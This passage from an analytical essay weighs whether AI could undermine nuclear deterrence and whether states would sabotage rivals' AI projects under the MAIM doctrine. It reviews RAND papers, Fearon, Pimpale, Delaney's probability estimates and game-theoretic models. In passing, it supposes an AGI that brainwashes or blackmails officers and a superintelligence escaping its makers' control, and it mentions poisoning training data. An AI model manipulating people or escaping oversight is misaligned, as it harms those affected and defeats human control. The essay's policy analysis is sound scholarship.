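Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, makes a stronger claim in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. A disarming strike depends on sensor fusion, which means combining radar, sonar, satellite images and other data to locate the weapons. As Fearon summarizes the book, Geist argues from theoretical computer science that this problem may be intractable for any computer, even a quantum one, and that a defender can make it harder by adding decoys. Fearon agrees with the general conclusion but bases his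 own case on the more modest claim that an attacker could never be confident of success. His argument seems safer, because intractability results usually concern the hardest cases of a problem, and an attacker might succeed with a good approximation.

AI would also help the defender hide. In his essay for the Modern War Institute, Rehman describes underwater drones that could adjust their signatures to imitate a missile submarine, and fake imagery spliced into an enemy's satellite feed. He expects AI to speed up the old contest between hiding and finding nuclear forces, in which any decisive lead may be brief and hard to recognize. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, adds that an attacker who knew only roughly where a submarine was would have to fire many warheads at open ocean. China, with about 600 warheads in all, would have fewer to spare than the United States.

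Fearon argues that a cyberattack could disable an enemy's command system only for a time, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or topple the government before the system recovered. States already keep their nuclear systems partly air-gapped (physically separate from outside networks) and could do so more strictly. For messages that must travel by radio, he suggests combining strong encryption with random codes printed on paper.

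### Bombs that do not come by missile

Fearon finds a perfect defense even less plausible. Some hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys multiply the number of objects a defender has to track. Even if AGI did produce a flawless missile shield, a state could deliver nuclear bombs without missiles. It could hide small devices in an adversary's cities, perhaps bringing them in along drug-smuggling routes, or release underwater vehicles from commercial ships near a port. Fearon mentions that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. Russia has also been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defenses.

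He adds that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the nuclear powers could put their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy vessel could hunt them. He credits the idea to Andrew Lim.

These remedies would restore deterrence without making anyone feel much safer. Fearon concedes that the arms racing needed to restore it could be costly and create new dangers. A government that discovered a foreign nuclear device in one of its cities would probably see it as a threat.

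### How much to imagine

Anyone can answer Fearon by imagining a more capable AI. Air gaps stop hackers, for example, but perhaps AGI could brainwash or blackmail the officers behind them. Fearon compares this way of arguing to Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players invent the rules as they go. He admits that he doesn't know what anyone could do about an AGI that could control officers this way, but he also doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the world's top five problems.

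His better reply is that if AGI might do anything physics permits, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere. A country would not want to win the race either, since it could not trust even its own leaders with such powers. But MAIM's proponents want AI development to continue, with states sabotaging only bids for dominance. To justify that, they need AI to be powerful enough to threaten a nuclear state but not so powerful that nobody should build it.

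Fearon focuses on what no intelligence could do. If a general chooses a line of attack by flipping a coin in private, no AI can predict the choice before the order goes out. Wars and crises depend on too many invisible interactions to be predicted exactly. Turning a brilliant design into a weapon that factories produce and soldiers know how to use takes thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests.

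Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, criticize Fearon for seeming to discount superintelligence because nobody can define it constructively. They answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely. Viruses were once hard to conceive of, and biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. This is a fair objection to Fearon's remarks about the definition, but his case against a disarming strike rests instead on limits of information and testing that would constrain any attacker.

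They also suggest that humans speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear arsenal may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them, unable to foresee a rifle. But if the comparison holds, it undermines every confident forecast about superintelligence, including the forecast that a rival who had it would threaten a nuclear power's survival.

### What remains of the threat to survival

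Hendrycks expects capabilities such as transparent oceans and a working missile shield to provoke sabotage, but Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat most of them. If Fearon is right, a government that fears for its submarines can build decoys or move its missiles, so it has no need to attack a data center in another nuclear power's territory. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI will not necessarily let one state completely dominate another as long as nuclear deterrence holds, but that it could if it undermines deterrence.

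MAIM also rests on the premise that survival is at stake if the leading state loses control of its AI. Fearon says he has no considered views on artificial entities with their own agency. A nuclear arsenal that deters governments offers no obvious protection against an AI that has escaped their control. If the Chinese government were convinced that an American laboratory was about to lose control of a superintelligence, it would still have a motive for sabotage, however secure its nuclear-armed submarines were.

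States may also sabotage one another when their survival is not at stake. They steal secrets and hack each other's networks for ordinary advantage, and covertly spoiling a training run would be far less risky for an attacker than a war. Fearon's argument weakens the case for desperate measures, but it gives a government little reason to give up low-risk sabotage that it can deny.

### The cost of a disarming strike

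Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation makes the most detailed opposing case. He argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and laser satellites can find even a stationary one down to about 200 meters in clear weather. Underwater drones could then follow it. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could stop the missiles that survived the first strike. Very accurate warheads could be small enough to produce little fallout, which might reduce the death toll from millions to tens of thousands and weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

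Pimpale expects AI to make such projects affordable by the mid-2030s by automating most of the engineering. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version, concludes that only the United States and China could plausibly attempt it.

The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralizing it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so an attacker that has to intercept surviving missiles spends more than its rival. If AI reduced the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the lagging country's missiles still cost $1 million, the ratio would reverse.

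But that is a hundredfold reduction, and the article forecasts that costs will fall by one order of magnitude. That would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, which would only make the two sides' costs equal. The longer version uses the phrase "orders of magnitude," which the reversal in the example would require.

Pimpale's evidence from company accounts suggests that even a tenfold cost reduction would be hard to achieve. At two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of spending, and overhead such as legal and finance work takes 21 or 22 percent. If AI eliminated both, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, the remaining costs, which include welding, assembly and materials, would also have to fall by roughly two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale gives a reason to expect some of this further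 reduction. A satellite's orientation sensor can cost more than $100,000, although its physical parts may cost only a few thousand, because so much of the price pays for testing and design. He also thinks military products have more costs to cut because of their paperwork and security clearances.

The article does not address decoys or bombs delivered by ship or truck, which are the cheapest countermeasures Fearon describes. They matter for the cost argument because a defender that can fool a $1 million weapon with a decoy costing, say, $10,000 can lag far behind in AI and still spend less than its opponent.

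Even so, Pimpale describes a motive for MAIM that doesn't require a sudden leap or a loss of control. A country that saw its rival heading for nuclear primacy could enlarge its arsenal, but at a worsening cost ratio. It could propose a treaty, which the rival would have little reason to sign. Or it could attack the rival's AI projects by poisoning data or sabotaging training runs. He warns that this works only before the rival has trained sufficiently capable AI. At that stage the satellites and interceptors would not exist yet, so a government would be taking a serious risk over what it thought the rival might build in ten years.

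### War to prevent a monopoly and war to keep one

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper from May 2025, Burdette and Demelash asked when political leaders would fight over AGI, setting aside the question of what it can do. They examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. They also found that a state was more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

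In their framework, a leader considering an attack would weigh four variables: the size and speed of the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether conflict with the rival seemed inevitable anyway. A leader could therefore be terrified of a rival's AI and still hold back because an attack would fail or lead to nuclear war. Fearon's argument applies to the first variable, since a power shift matters less if it can't end in conquest, and nuclear retaliation would add to the attacker's losses.

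The second finding fits poorly with MAIM, which is mainly about laggards stopping a leader. One plausible explanation is that a state with AGI knows what the technology can do and may expect it to help in the attack, whereas a laggard would be taking a risk against a stronger opponent over a capability that nobody has seen. But if the winner of the race is the state most likely to attack, the laggards have more reason to keep it from winning. It is somewhat reassuring that the United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not go to war to preserve it.

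By October 2025, RAND had a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which keeps both conclusions. The main change in its abstract is that the comparison now concerns "preventive attacks" instead of preventive war. This makes the comparison more relevant to MAIM, whose proponents expect most sabotage to stop well short of war. But the judgment of low probability still refers to war, so it doesn't show that cyberattacks on data centers are unlikely.

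The revised paper also describes when leaders might "roll the iron dice," a phrase that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes in his newsletter (Clark 2025, *Import AI 430*). They would have to believe that AGI would leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and that force could prevent this without escalating to a general war that might destroy them anyway. Leaders rarely hold both beliefs, at least when their rival has a large nuclear arsenal. Clark concludes that much depends on whether leaders become convinced of AGI's importance.

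Burdette and Mueller reached a similar verdict with two colleagues in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, a July 2025 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Rendall and colleagues, who are more worried about AI than the RAND writers, also doubt that either superpower would go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Their main exception is a visible intelligence explosion. They point out that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba and might do so again to avoid a decisive disadvantage. They add that the AI race could make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, because Taiwan produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

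### What leaders believe

Even if Fearon is right about submarines, he could be wrong about what governments will do. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller argues that deterrence depends less on the actual pace and consequences of AGI than on what decision makers believe about them. The volume's editors connect his chapter to Fearon's, arguing that fear of a disarming strike could lead a state to attack even if such a strike is technically unrealistic.

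Mueller examined this fear in July 2025 in *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper that draws on the history of power shifts and nuclear proliferation. He lists four things that enthusiasts expect AGI to provide: irresistible offensive power, invulnerable defenses, explosive growth, and tools for manipulating an adversary's politics. Uncertainty about these could lead some leaders to attack because they can't rule out the worst, while others might hesitate to take a great risk against a danger whose size and timing they can't judge. Mueller concludes that governments should take seriously the pressures for preventive action both before and after AGI appears.

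Fearon thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Michael Horowitz, who helped edit the volume containing Fearon's chapter, suggests how such a crisis might begin. He studies AI built for specific military tasks, not AGI, and argues that the more confidence a nuclear state has in its second-strike forces, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways, such as automating decisions that people could take time to make.

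He illustrates the danger with a false alarm from 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be false. A government that feared for its retaliatory forces might want a faster response and leave less room for judgment like Petrov's. It would also have to train its warning software on simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones.

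Horowitz adds that people tend to overrate a new technology at first and may underrate it later, once it has improved. During the first phase, a government could fear a rival's AI too much and trust its own too much. This supports Mueller's point about beliefs but suggests a different response to the fear. Instead of sabotaging the rival's data centers, a frightened nuclear power might put its own missiles on higher alert, which would be easier and perhaps more dangerous.

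### How the race looks from China

Most English-language analysis of Chinese thinking does not suggest that Beijing feels the fear MAIM predicts. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They regard the competition as gradual, care as much about applying AI widely as about having the best model, and think open-source models will help China gain influence abroad.

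Delaney expects China to watch American AI closely and to judge the risk of its own disempowerment fairly well. Delaney also reports that influential people in China are more skeptical than their American counterparts that large language models will scale to superintelligence. Beijing has little to fear from the current approach if these skeptics are right, but if not, it could discover the danger late, when it would have the least time to consider a response.

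Mueller raises the possibility that China is content to be a "fast follower." It might let American companies reach AGI first, steal what it can, and rely on its ability to put the technology to use. An attack would then destroy research that China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control and use a private company's AGI. The fast-follower plan is plausible partly because American laboratories may be unable to keep their secrets. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a large lead is unlikely if well-resourced competitors can steal a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and improve on them.

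In the most recent assessment, from October 2026, Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or acting as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that actors associated with the United States have built and promoted almost the entire story of such a race. But they also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence, and they warn that the American story could push China into racing.

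All this evidence is limited because it comes from public statements and behavior, and a government that feared a decisive defeat would have good reason to keep quiet about it. Chinese analysts have also shown interest in the military questions. Rehman reports in a Modern War Institute essay that some have discussed using groups of long-range underwater drones to track American missile submarines through narrow passages. The evidence makes an imminent Chinese attack on American AI look unlikely, but it is much less useful for predicting what Beijing would do if its assessment of AI changed.

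### Whether superintelligence will arrive gradually

Mazarr thinks leaders will see that superintelligence is arriving gradually and unevenly, and that this will reduce the temptation to attack. He expects this path because biology and strategic decision making involve too much chance and interaction for greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains, and because discoveries must still be validated and goods manufactured. He also expects true superintelligence to require new training methods beyond the current kind of language model, which would make progress more uneven.

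Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt this forecast's claim about speed. They think the crucial role that AI coding agents now play in building new AI systems is arguably an early stage of an intelligence explosion. People also expect AGI much sooner than they did a few years ago, many of them within a decade.

They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave AI a 50 percent chance of being able to outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological development would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

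The survey records opinions, and even the acceleration it describes could take several years, whereas MAIM's argument requires an abrupt leap. Mazarr could be right that superintelligence will come in many steps but wrong about how much time leaders will have between them.

Faster progress could also widen the capability gap between countries even if China's lag in months did not grow. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* cites estimates that open-source Chinese models trail the best American systems by three to seven months. If the best models gained 12 points a year on some test, a seven-month lag would amount to 7 points. If progress became three times as fast, the same lag would amount to 21 points.

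Military consequences would still take longer to appear. The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months matters little when armed forces need years to absorb AI, and Pimpale puts even an affordable disarming strike in the mid-2030s. Mazarr's argument would reassure Chinese and American leaders only if they focused more on this slow conversion into weapons than on the rapid improvement of the models, even though model scores are much easier to see.

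## The view that states will threaten sabotage whether or not it is wise

A government that sees a rival's models improve every month may act before it knows what weapons they will lead to. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that such a government would consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They attribute most of the dangers that the RAND authors find in the doctrine to the race for superintelligence itself. For example, bad intelligence could lead a state to attack a harmless project, but a frightened state would have the same bad intelligence without the doctrine.

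### Pressure without a doctrine

The first steps toward sabotage need little foresight from political leaders, because intelligence agencies and military cyber units routinely spy on foreign technology and prepare attacks on rivals' networks. Hendrycks and Khoja make this point against Wildeford and Delaney, who doubt that governments would recognize the danger in time. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, a leader who becomes alarmed late will already have some means of attack.

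*Against racing to AGI* also restates the argument for MAIM that threatening or carrying out sabotage costs a state much less than a massive investment in winning the race, and is less likely to fail. These advantages matter most to a country that could not win anyway. Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote in TIME that Vladimir Putin has little chance of getting superintelligence first and would not stand by while the United States did. Delaney agrees that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a country like Russia might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. However, Russia has far more nuclear warheads than China, so Fearon's doubts about the motive, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, apply even more strongly to Russia.

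Governments now regard training a large model as normal business and bombing a data center as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do, and remark that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. But there may be no demonstration of AI's power as clear as Hiroshima before sabotage would have to happen. A reader who commented on Delaney's review expects Beijing to recognize AI's potential soon enough, after cyberattacks by criminals or other states. The same reader gives a counterexample in which Soviet leaders endorsed a false theory of genetics, which by the reader's account held back their own biological weapons program for decades.

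### The claim of self-defense

Hendrycks and Khoja answer RAND's charge of coercion by calling threats of sabotage self-defense. They consider such threats proportionate because anyone with complete power could get around the nuclear deterrence that now protects whole populations from attack.

The argument is strongest when a project is about to escape its makers' control, because a foreign government would then be in danger whatever the makers intended. It is weaker when the fear is domination, because the saboteur has to know that the project is a bid for power. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to show that leading companies expect AI to speed up AI research. Dario Amodei wrote that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage, and Sam Altman imagined doing ten years of research in one. Those remarks would alarm a Chinese planner, but they come from companies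 with commercial reasons to automate research, and such a company could begin recursive AI development as a business decision, without any president's approval.

Both sides can also claim self-defense. If the United States and China each run a project that could end in dominance, each may sabotage the other on the same grounds, and the argument gives neither a reason to stop. The self-defense claim therefore supports the prediction that states will threaten sabotage more than it supports the policy of doing so, since leaders find it easier to do what they can justify at home and abroad.

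### Two ways to lower the risk of war

Hendrycks and Khoja's general reply has the same limit. The chance of a war over AI sabotage is roughly the chance that some state commits sabotage multiplied by the chance that sabotage leads to war. Their reply establishes that a state might commit sabotage even without MAIM, but the RAND authors fear that a standing threat would make sabotage more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that escalation ladders, regular communication and inspections would reduce the chance of sabotage leading to war by enough to offset that increase.

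If the chance of sabotage without MAIM were 20 percent, and the chance that sabotage led to war were 30 percent, the risk of war would be 6 percent. If MAIM doubled the chance of sabotage to 40 percent but cut the chance of escalation to 10 percent, the risk would fall to 4 percent. If it cut the chance of escalation only to 20 percent, the risk would rise to 8 percent. Nobody knows the real figures, but pointing out that the race is dangerous even without MAIM does not settle which case is closer to the truth.

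On policy, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states will not hurry to let foreigners inspect their data centers without a strong reason, and will not trust a voluntary halt unless they can detect violations and stop them. They say the threat of sabotage gives states both a reason to accept inspections and a way to enforce a halt. To answer this argument, critics have to show that governments would accept inspections for some other reason or could do without them.

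Several readers noticed that the forecast easily turns into advocacy. One commenter on the LessWrong discussion *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* complained that *Superintelligence Strategy* kept presenting what its authors wanted as inevitable, as if to bring it about. A defender of the paper, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, conceded that it could have separated forecast from recommendation more clearly and proposed a way to do so. In this commenter's version, the forecast is that large AI projects need enormous concentrations of computing power, that states can watch and cripple such projects, and that a widening gap in capabilities gives them a motive. The recommendation is that states should keep their projects vulnerable even when technology would let them protect them.

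This more careful version also makes the forecast less certain, because governments can change how vulnerable their projects are. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar scenario under the name "Threat of Sabotage." The scenario largely requires security at the main AI projects to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival states to observe and interfere with the work. Nothing ensures that a company's security will stay within that range, since a company that defends itself well against criminals may also become harder for foreign governments to penetrate.

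### Delaney's three premises

Delaney's review, published on the website of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expressed the forecast as probabilities. It treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, although the reasoning applies to any pair of rivals. The second premise assumes that the first is true, and the third assumes both.

| Premise | What it requires | Probability |
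|---|---|---|
| China expects to be disempowered | China believes that if only the United States had superintelligence, the Communist Party would fall or China would stop being a great power | About 70% |
| China sabotages American AI | Its attacks delay American AI development by at least six months | About 60% |
| The United States gives way | It backs down rather than risk a third world war | About 60% |

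The product is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, so Delaney puts the chance of MAIM as a forecast at about 25 percent.

The first premise depends partly on the speed of progress. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would create the danger and leave time to see it. But spies can report what an American laboratory is doing more easily than analysts can predict what will follow.

The main argument for the second premise is that China could not trust American promises, because the usual international pressures would no longer bind the United States once it had a decisive strategic advantage. Delaney considers the unusual remedy of having the American government write into its AI's specifications that the system must not help overthrow foreign governments, though Washington may be unwilling to accept such a strict limit. Beijing might find more reassurance in the harm that a confrontation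 could do to the United States. Even if sure of winning, the United States might prefer trade and economic growth, especially if a few Chinese missiles could survive to hit American cities.

The third premise depends on what Americans want. Delaney doubts that voters care much about gaining a decisive advantage over China but thinks they would care very much about avoiding a nuclear war. China would probably have to limit its own AI too, which would make a mutual slowdown easier for Americans to accept. But hawks could present any concession as surrender, and American leaders might think China was bluffing, since Beijing has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing.

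### What counts as success

The six-month condition excludes sabotage that causes only minor disruption. Chinese hackers could attack American laboratories every week without making the second premise true if the attacks caused little delay. Six months is also about the size of the American lead that Wildeford and Delaney described in 2025, so a delay of that length could let China catch up if its own work continued.

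But Delaney's definition is hard to reconcile with the conclusion. If the second premise already includes a six-month delay, the chance of such a delay is the product of the first two numbers, or 42 percent, whether or not the United States backs down afterward. The 25 percent would then be the chance of a delay followed by American restraint. Delaney seems to have meant that the second premise requires only a serious campaign of sabotage, because the arguments against the third premise include the possibility that the attacks fail to slow American development. On that reading, 25 percent is the chance that such a campaign happens and works.

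The calculation leaves out the outcome MAIM's supporters would like best, in which the United States holds back because it expects sabotage and China never needs to attack. The second premise would then be false even though deterrence had succeeded. Delaney acknowledges that a government expecting sabotage might choose not to race, at least visibly, and words the conclusion to cover threats as well as actions. The 25 percent estimate is therefore too low for MAIM as its proponents define it, unless the number for the second premise already includes cases in which a threat was enough.

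### Links between the premises

Delaney describes the three premises as largely independent and then multiplies their probabilities. The multiplication is valid even without independence, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier premises hold. The 60 percent for American restraint must therefore be the probability of restraint given that China has already decided to attack.

As Delaney points out, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard. China would therefore tend to attack when it had reason to expect restraint. Suppose the American government is equally likely to be timid or defiant, and that a timid one would back down 90 percent of the time and a defiant one 30 percent, for an average of 60 percent. If China can partly tell which kind it faces, it might sabotage the timid government with 80 percent probability and the defiant one with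 40 percent, which also averages 60 percent. The United States would then back down in 70 percent of the cases in which China attacks, and the overall result would rise from 25 percent to about 29 percent.

Other links between the premises could lower the probability that all of them hold. Delaney notes that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. But an American government at war would also find it harder to give way, so a war that makes the second premise more likely could make the third less likely.

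### Putting in a critic's numbers

The RAND critics do not assign probabilities to these premises. Mazarr's expectation of gradual progress and Fearon's confidence in nuclear deterrence are reasons to lower the first probability, and doubts about whether sabotage would work are reasons to lower the second. The lower figures in this table are hypothetical.

| Change to Delaney's figures | Calculation | Result |
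|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |
| China probably does not fear disempowerment | 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 11% |
| China probably does not attack, or attacks without much effect | 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.6 | 8% |
| The United States probably does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.2 | 8% |
| The first two doubts together | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.6 | 4% |

If a critic wins one of these arguments, MAIM is a poor bet, but an 8 percent danger would still deserve planning. The first number may also be harder to reduce than it looks, because it concerns what China believes.

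One commenter on the review nevertheless thinks 70 percent is too high. The commenter pictures the leadership as elderly party officials advised by executives of Chinese technology companies, who can always claim that their companies are only slightly behind. Such leaders might track the danger of disempowerment without ever becoming sure enough of it to risk a war.

Burdette and Demelash's low estimate cannot replace the figure for the second premise, because it covers only war. The reader who raised the Soviet example gives 90 percent to Chinese fear, 70 percent to American restraint, and either 95 percent to low-level sabotage or 20 percent to extreme attacks. Multiplying the first two figures by each of the last two gives about 60 percent for low-level sabotage and 13 percent for extreme attacks (the commenter gives 17 for the latter). Optimists and pessimists about the forecast could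 therefore disagree mostly because they count different things as sabotage. The 95 percent estimate does not include Delaney's six-month condition, and the commenter suspects that low-level attacks might not slow the United States significantly.

### Whether to want the forecast to come true

Delaney assesses the recommendation separately by comparing three outcomes: MAIM leads to a nuclear war, MAIM produces a negotiated slowdown, or China does nothing and the United States races ahead alone. The result depends on whether extra time would help researchers solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend.

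The trade favors MAIM when (1 − *q*) × *s* × *v* is greater than *a*, where *q* is the chance that MAIM ends in nuclear war, *s* is the chance of solving alignment with extra time, *a* is the chance without it, and *v* is the value of a future shared with China relative to one that the United States dominates. This assumes that nuclear war and failed alignment both have a value of zero. If *a* is 0.5, *v* is 0.9 and *s* is 0.8, MAIM is better as long as the risk of nuclear war is below about 31 percent. If extra time raises the chance of alignment only to 0.6, the acceptable risk falls to about 7 percent. A person who expects extra time to help little should therefore find MAIM unattractive even if the forecast is correct.

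Delaney's list of policies for people who prefer MAIM includes making China more aware of the dangers of a race to superintelligence and more worried about them. This is uncomfortable because it would deliberately make the first premise more likely to be true. Clark calls the problem a trap for everyone who works on AI policy, since leaders who understand what powerful AI could do may be more likely to attack, while leaders who are kept uninformed will face it unprepared.

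### Root's sabotage games

RAND's own work, Root's model of mutual sabotage, gives the most formal support to the defenders' claim that sabotage needs no doctrine. The following payoffs are illustrative, not Root's, but they have the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma that begins the model. The first number in each cell is the American payoff.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
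| **United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever China does, the United States gets 1 point more from sabotage than from cooperation. The same is true for China, so both choose sabotage and get 1 point each, when they would have gotten 3 each if both had cooperated.

If an AGI breakthrough seemed likely to produce one of Root's "wonder weapons," the payoff for being the only state to sabotage might rise from 4 to 10, because delaying the rival could determine which state gets the weapon. A promise to cooperate would then be much harder to believe.

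Two countries normally find it easier to cooperate when they expect to meet repeatedly, because each can threaten to answer one act of sabotage with sabotage in every later round. For this threat to sustain cooperation with the payoffs in the table, the countries must value the next round at least one-third as much as the present one. With the wonder weapon, the requirement rises to seven-ninths, or about 78 percent.

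Repetition probably makes matters worse in Root's model because a race to AGI may end before anyone can punish a saboteur. Two patient governments might value the next round at 95 percent of the present one. If each round also carries a 20 percent chance of a breakthrough that ends the contest, that value falls to 76 percent (0.95 × 0.8), and cooperation fails. Root next adds preemptive strikes, which would worsen the problem in the same way, because a country that has lost its means of retaliation cannot punish anyone.

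The shared dangers that Root adds last can change the result. If any sabotage took 2 points from both sides in the example, a lone saboteur would get 2, less than the 3 from cooperating, so neither country would want to sabotage first. Mutual sabotage would also remain an equilibrium, because a country under attack would still do better by attacking back. Each country would therefore need some assurance that the other would not attack.

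That result depends on sabotage making the shared danger worse. MAIM's supporters often assume that sabotage would reduce it by stopping a project that was about to lose control of its AI. The shared danger would then be another reason to attack. Root describes the cooperation in the model as support for nonproliferation, which is more modest than a joint halt to superintelligence and is already one of the three parts of *Superintelligence Strategy*.

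### A race without sabotage

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), the two countries instead choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by putting less effort into safety. Neither can attack the other's projects.

In this RAND model, one of the two countries is certain to get AGI first. The first receives *A* and the second receives *B*, which is smaller when being first is an advantage. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability *x*, which is below one-half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for accidents, misuse and conflict between great powers. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*.

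With *A* = 10, *B* = 4 and *x* = 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The result then depends on whether the shared cost is more or less than 1.2.

| Choices | Payoffs if *c* = 1 | Payoffs if *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 7 each | 7 each |
| One accelerates | 7.2 for the faster, 4.8 for the slower | 6.2 for the faster, 3.8 for the slower |
| Both accelerate | 6 each | 5 each |

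When *c* is 1, accelerating is always better for each country, but both end up worse off when they do, which makes the race a Prisoner's Dilemma. When *c* is 2, each country prefers the baseline if its rival keeps to it, but still accelerates if its rival does, so the problem becomes one of trust. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) credits the RAND study with bringing together writers who describe the AI race as a Prisoner's Dilemma and those who call it a trust dilemma.

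Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. They find that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to come soon, provided that both countries gain more in the meantime from restraint than from racing. In one version, both keep to the baseline pace until one defects, after which both accelerate for good. Under the same condition, this sustains cooperation if AGI is very unlikely in any given round. As AGI gets closer, the incentive to be first matters more. The model holds the chance of AGI constant from round to round, so it does not show how two countries' choices would change as AGI approached. But it suggests a problem for MAIM, because restraint would be easiest to arrange before it seemed necessary.

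In this model, when *c* is 1, a country gains only 0.2 by accelerating alone. To keep it from breaking a mutual restraint, MAIM would have to make it expect to lose more than 0.2 to sabotage. If the expected loss were above 1.2, the country would keep to the baseline even while its rival raced.

As in the example of the leader and the laggard, the threat of sabotage works only if saboteurs spare countries that show restraint. The more certain frightened states are to sabotage their rivals whatever those rivals do, the less the threat can deter, which is a problem for the defenders' strongest claim.

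### How far the games can be trusted

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result than the RAND race model. In its model of the AGI race, a worse catastrophe does not discourage anyone from going ahead, because waiting does not make a disaster less likely, and the follower ends up completely dominated if the leader keeps control of its AGI. Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, waiting keeps the peace, so a more destructive war gives each side more reason not to strike first.

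Both models give the same result for a country whose rival is already accelerating. In the RAND example, that country suffers the shared harm whatever it does, so the harm doesn't affect its decision. The models differ because Abraham and colleagues allow for both countries holding back together. They also let the country that finishes second benefit from adopting the technology, which makes losing the race tolerable. For anyone who accepts Fearon's view of nuclear deterrence, the least convincing assumption in the bleaker model should be that the leader totally dominates the follower.

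Games like these are useful for checking what follows from a set of assumptions, such as whether two governments can end up sabotaging each other without either being aggressive or irrational. They cannot establish how large the advantage of being first would be or whether sabotage would succeed, because the modelers assume both at the start. Countries sabotage each other in Root's model partly because Root included that option, which Abraham and colleagues left out of theirs. Both models also treat the United States as a single player, although private companies make many of the decisions about American AI.

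Abraham and colleagues say their model assumes that both countries see the same risks and rewards, which may be its most important simplification. If they see them differently, one optimistic government is enough to start the race. Suppose American leaders put the shared cost at 1 and Chinese leaders put it at 2. The Americans accelerate because they do better that way whatever China does. The Chinese would have preferred mutual restraint, but they then accelerate too, because doing so gives them a payoff of 5 rather than 3.8.

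## Whether sabotage could stop a rival's AI project

In Root's game, either player can simply choose sabotage. A real government would have to find out whether its air force and hackers could carry it out, and its rival would be trying to judge the same thing. MAIM depends on the attacker's capability more than nuclear deterrence does, because every data center the attacker misses keeps running.

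In the earlier example, a government would lose very little from a failed bid for superintelligence, so it would give up only if it expected sabotage to succeed about 98 percent of the time. If it would lose more, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest in their reply, it would give up at about 67 percent.

Sabotage can only delay a rival's AI project, since no attack can remove a country's knowledge of how to train its models. Delaney's threshold for success was a six-month delay, which would matter little in most nuclear weapons programs but could erase most or all of the American lead in AI. If repeated attacks made a project lose six months of work every year, it would take twice as long.

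### Dozens of targets or hundreds

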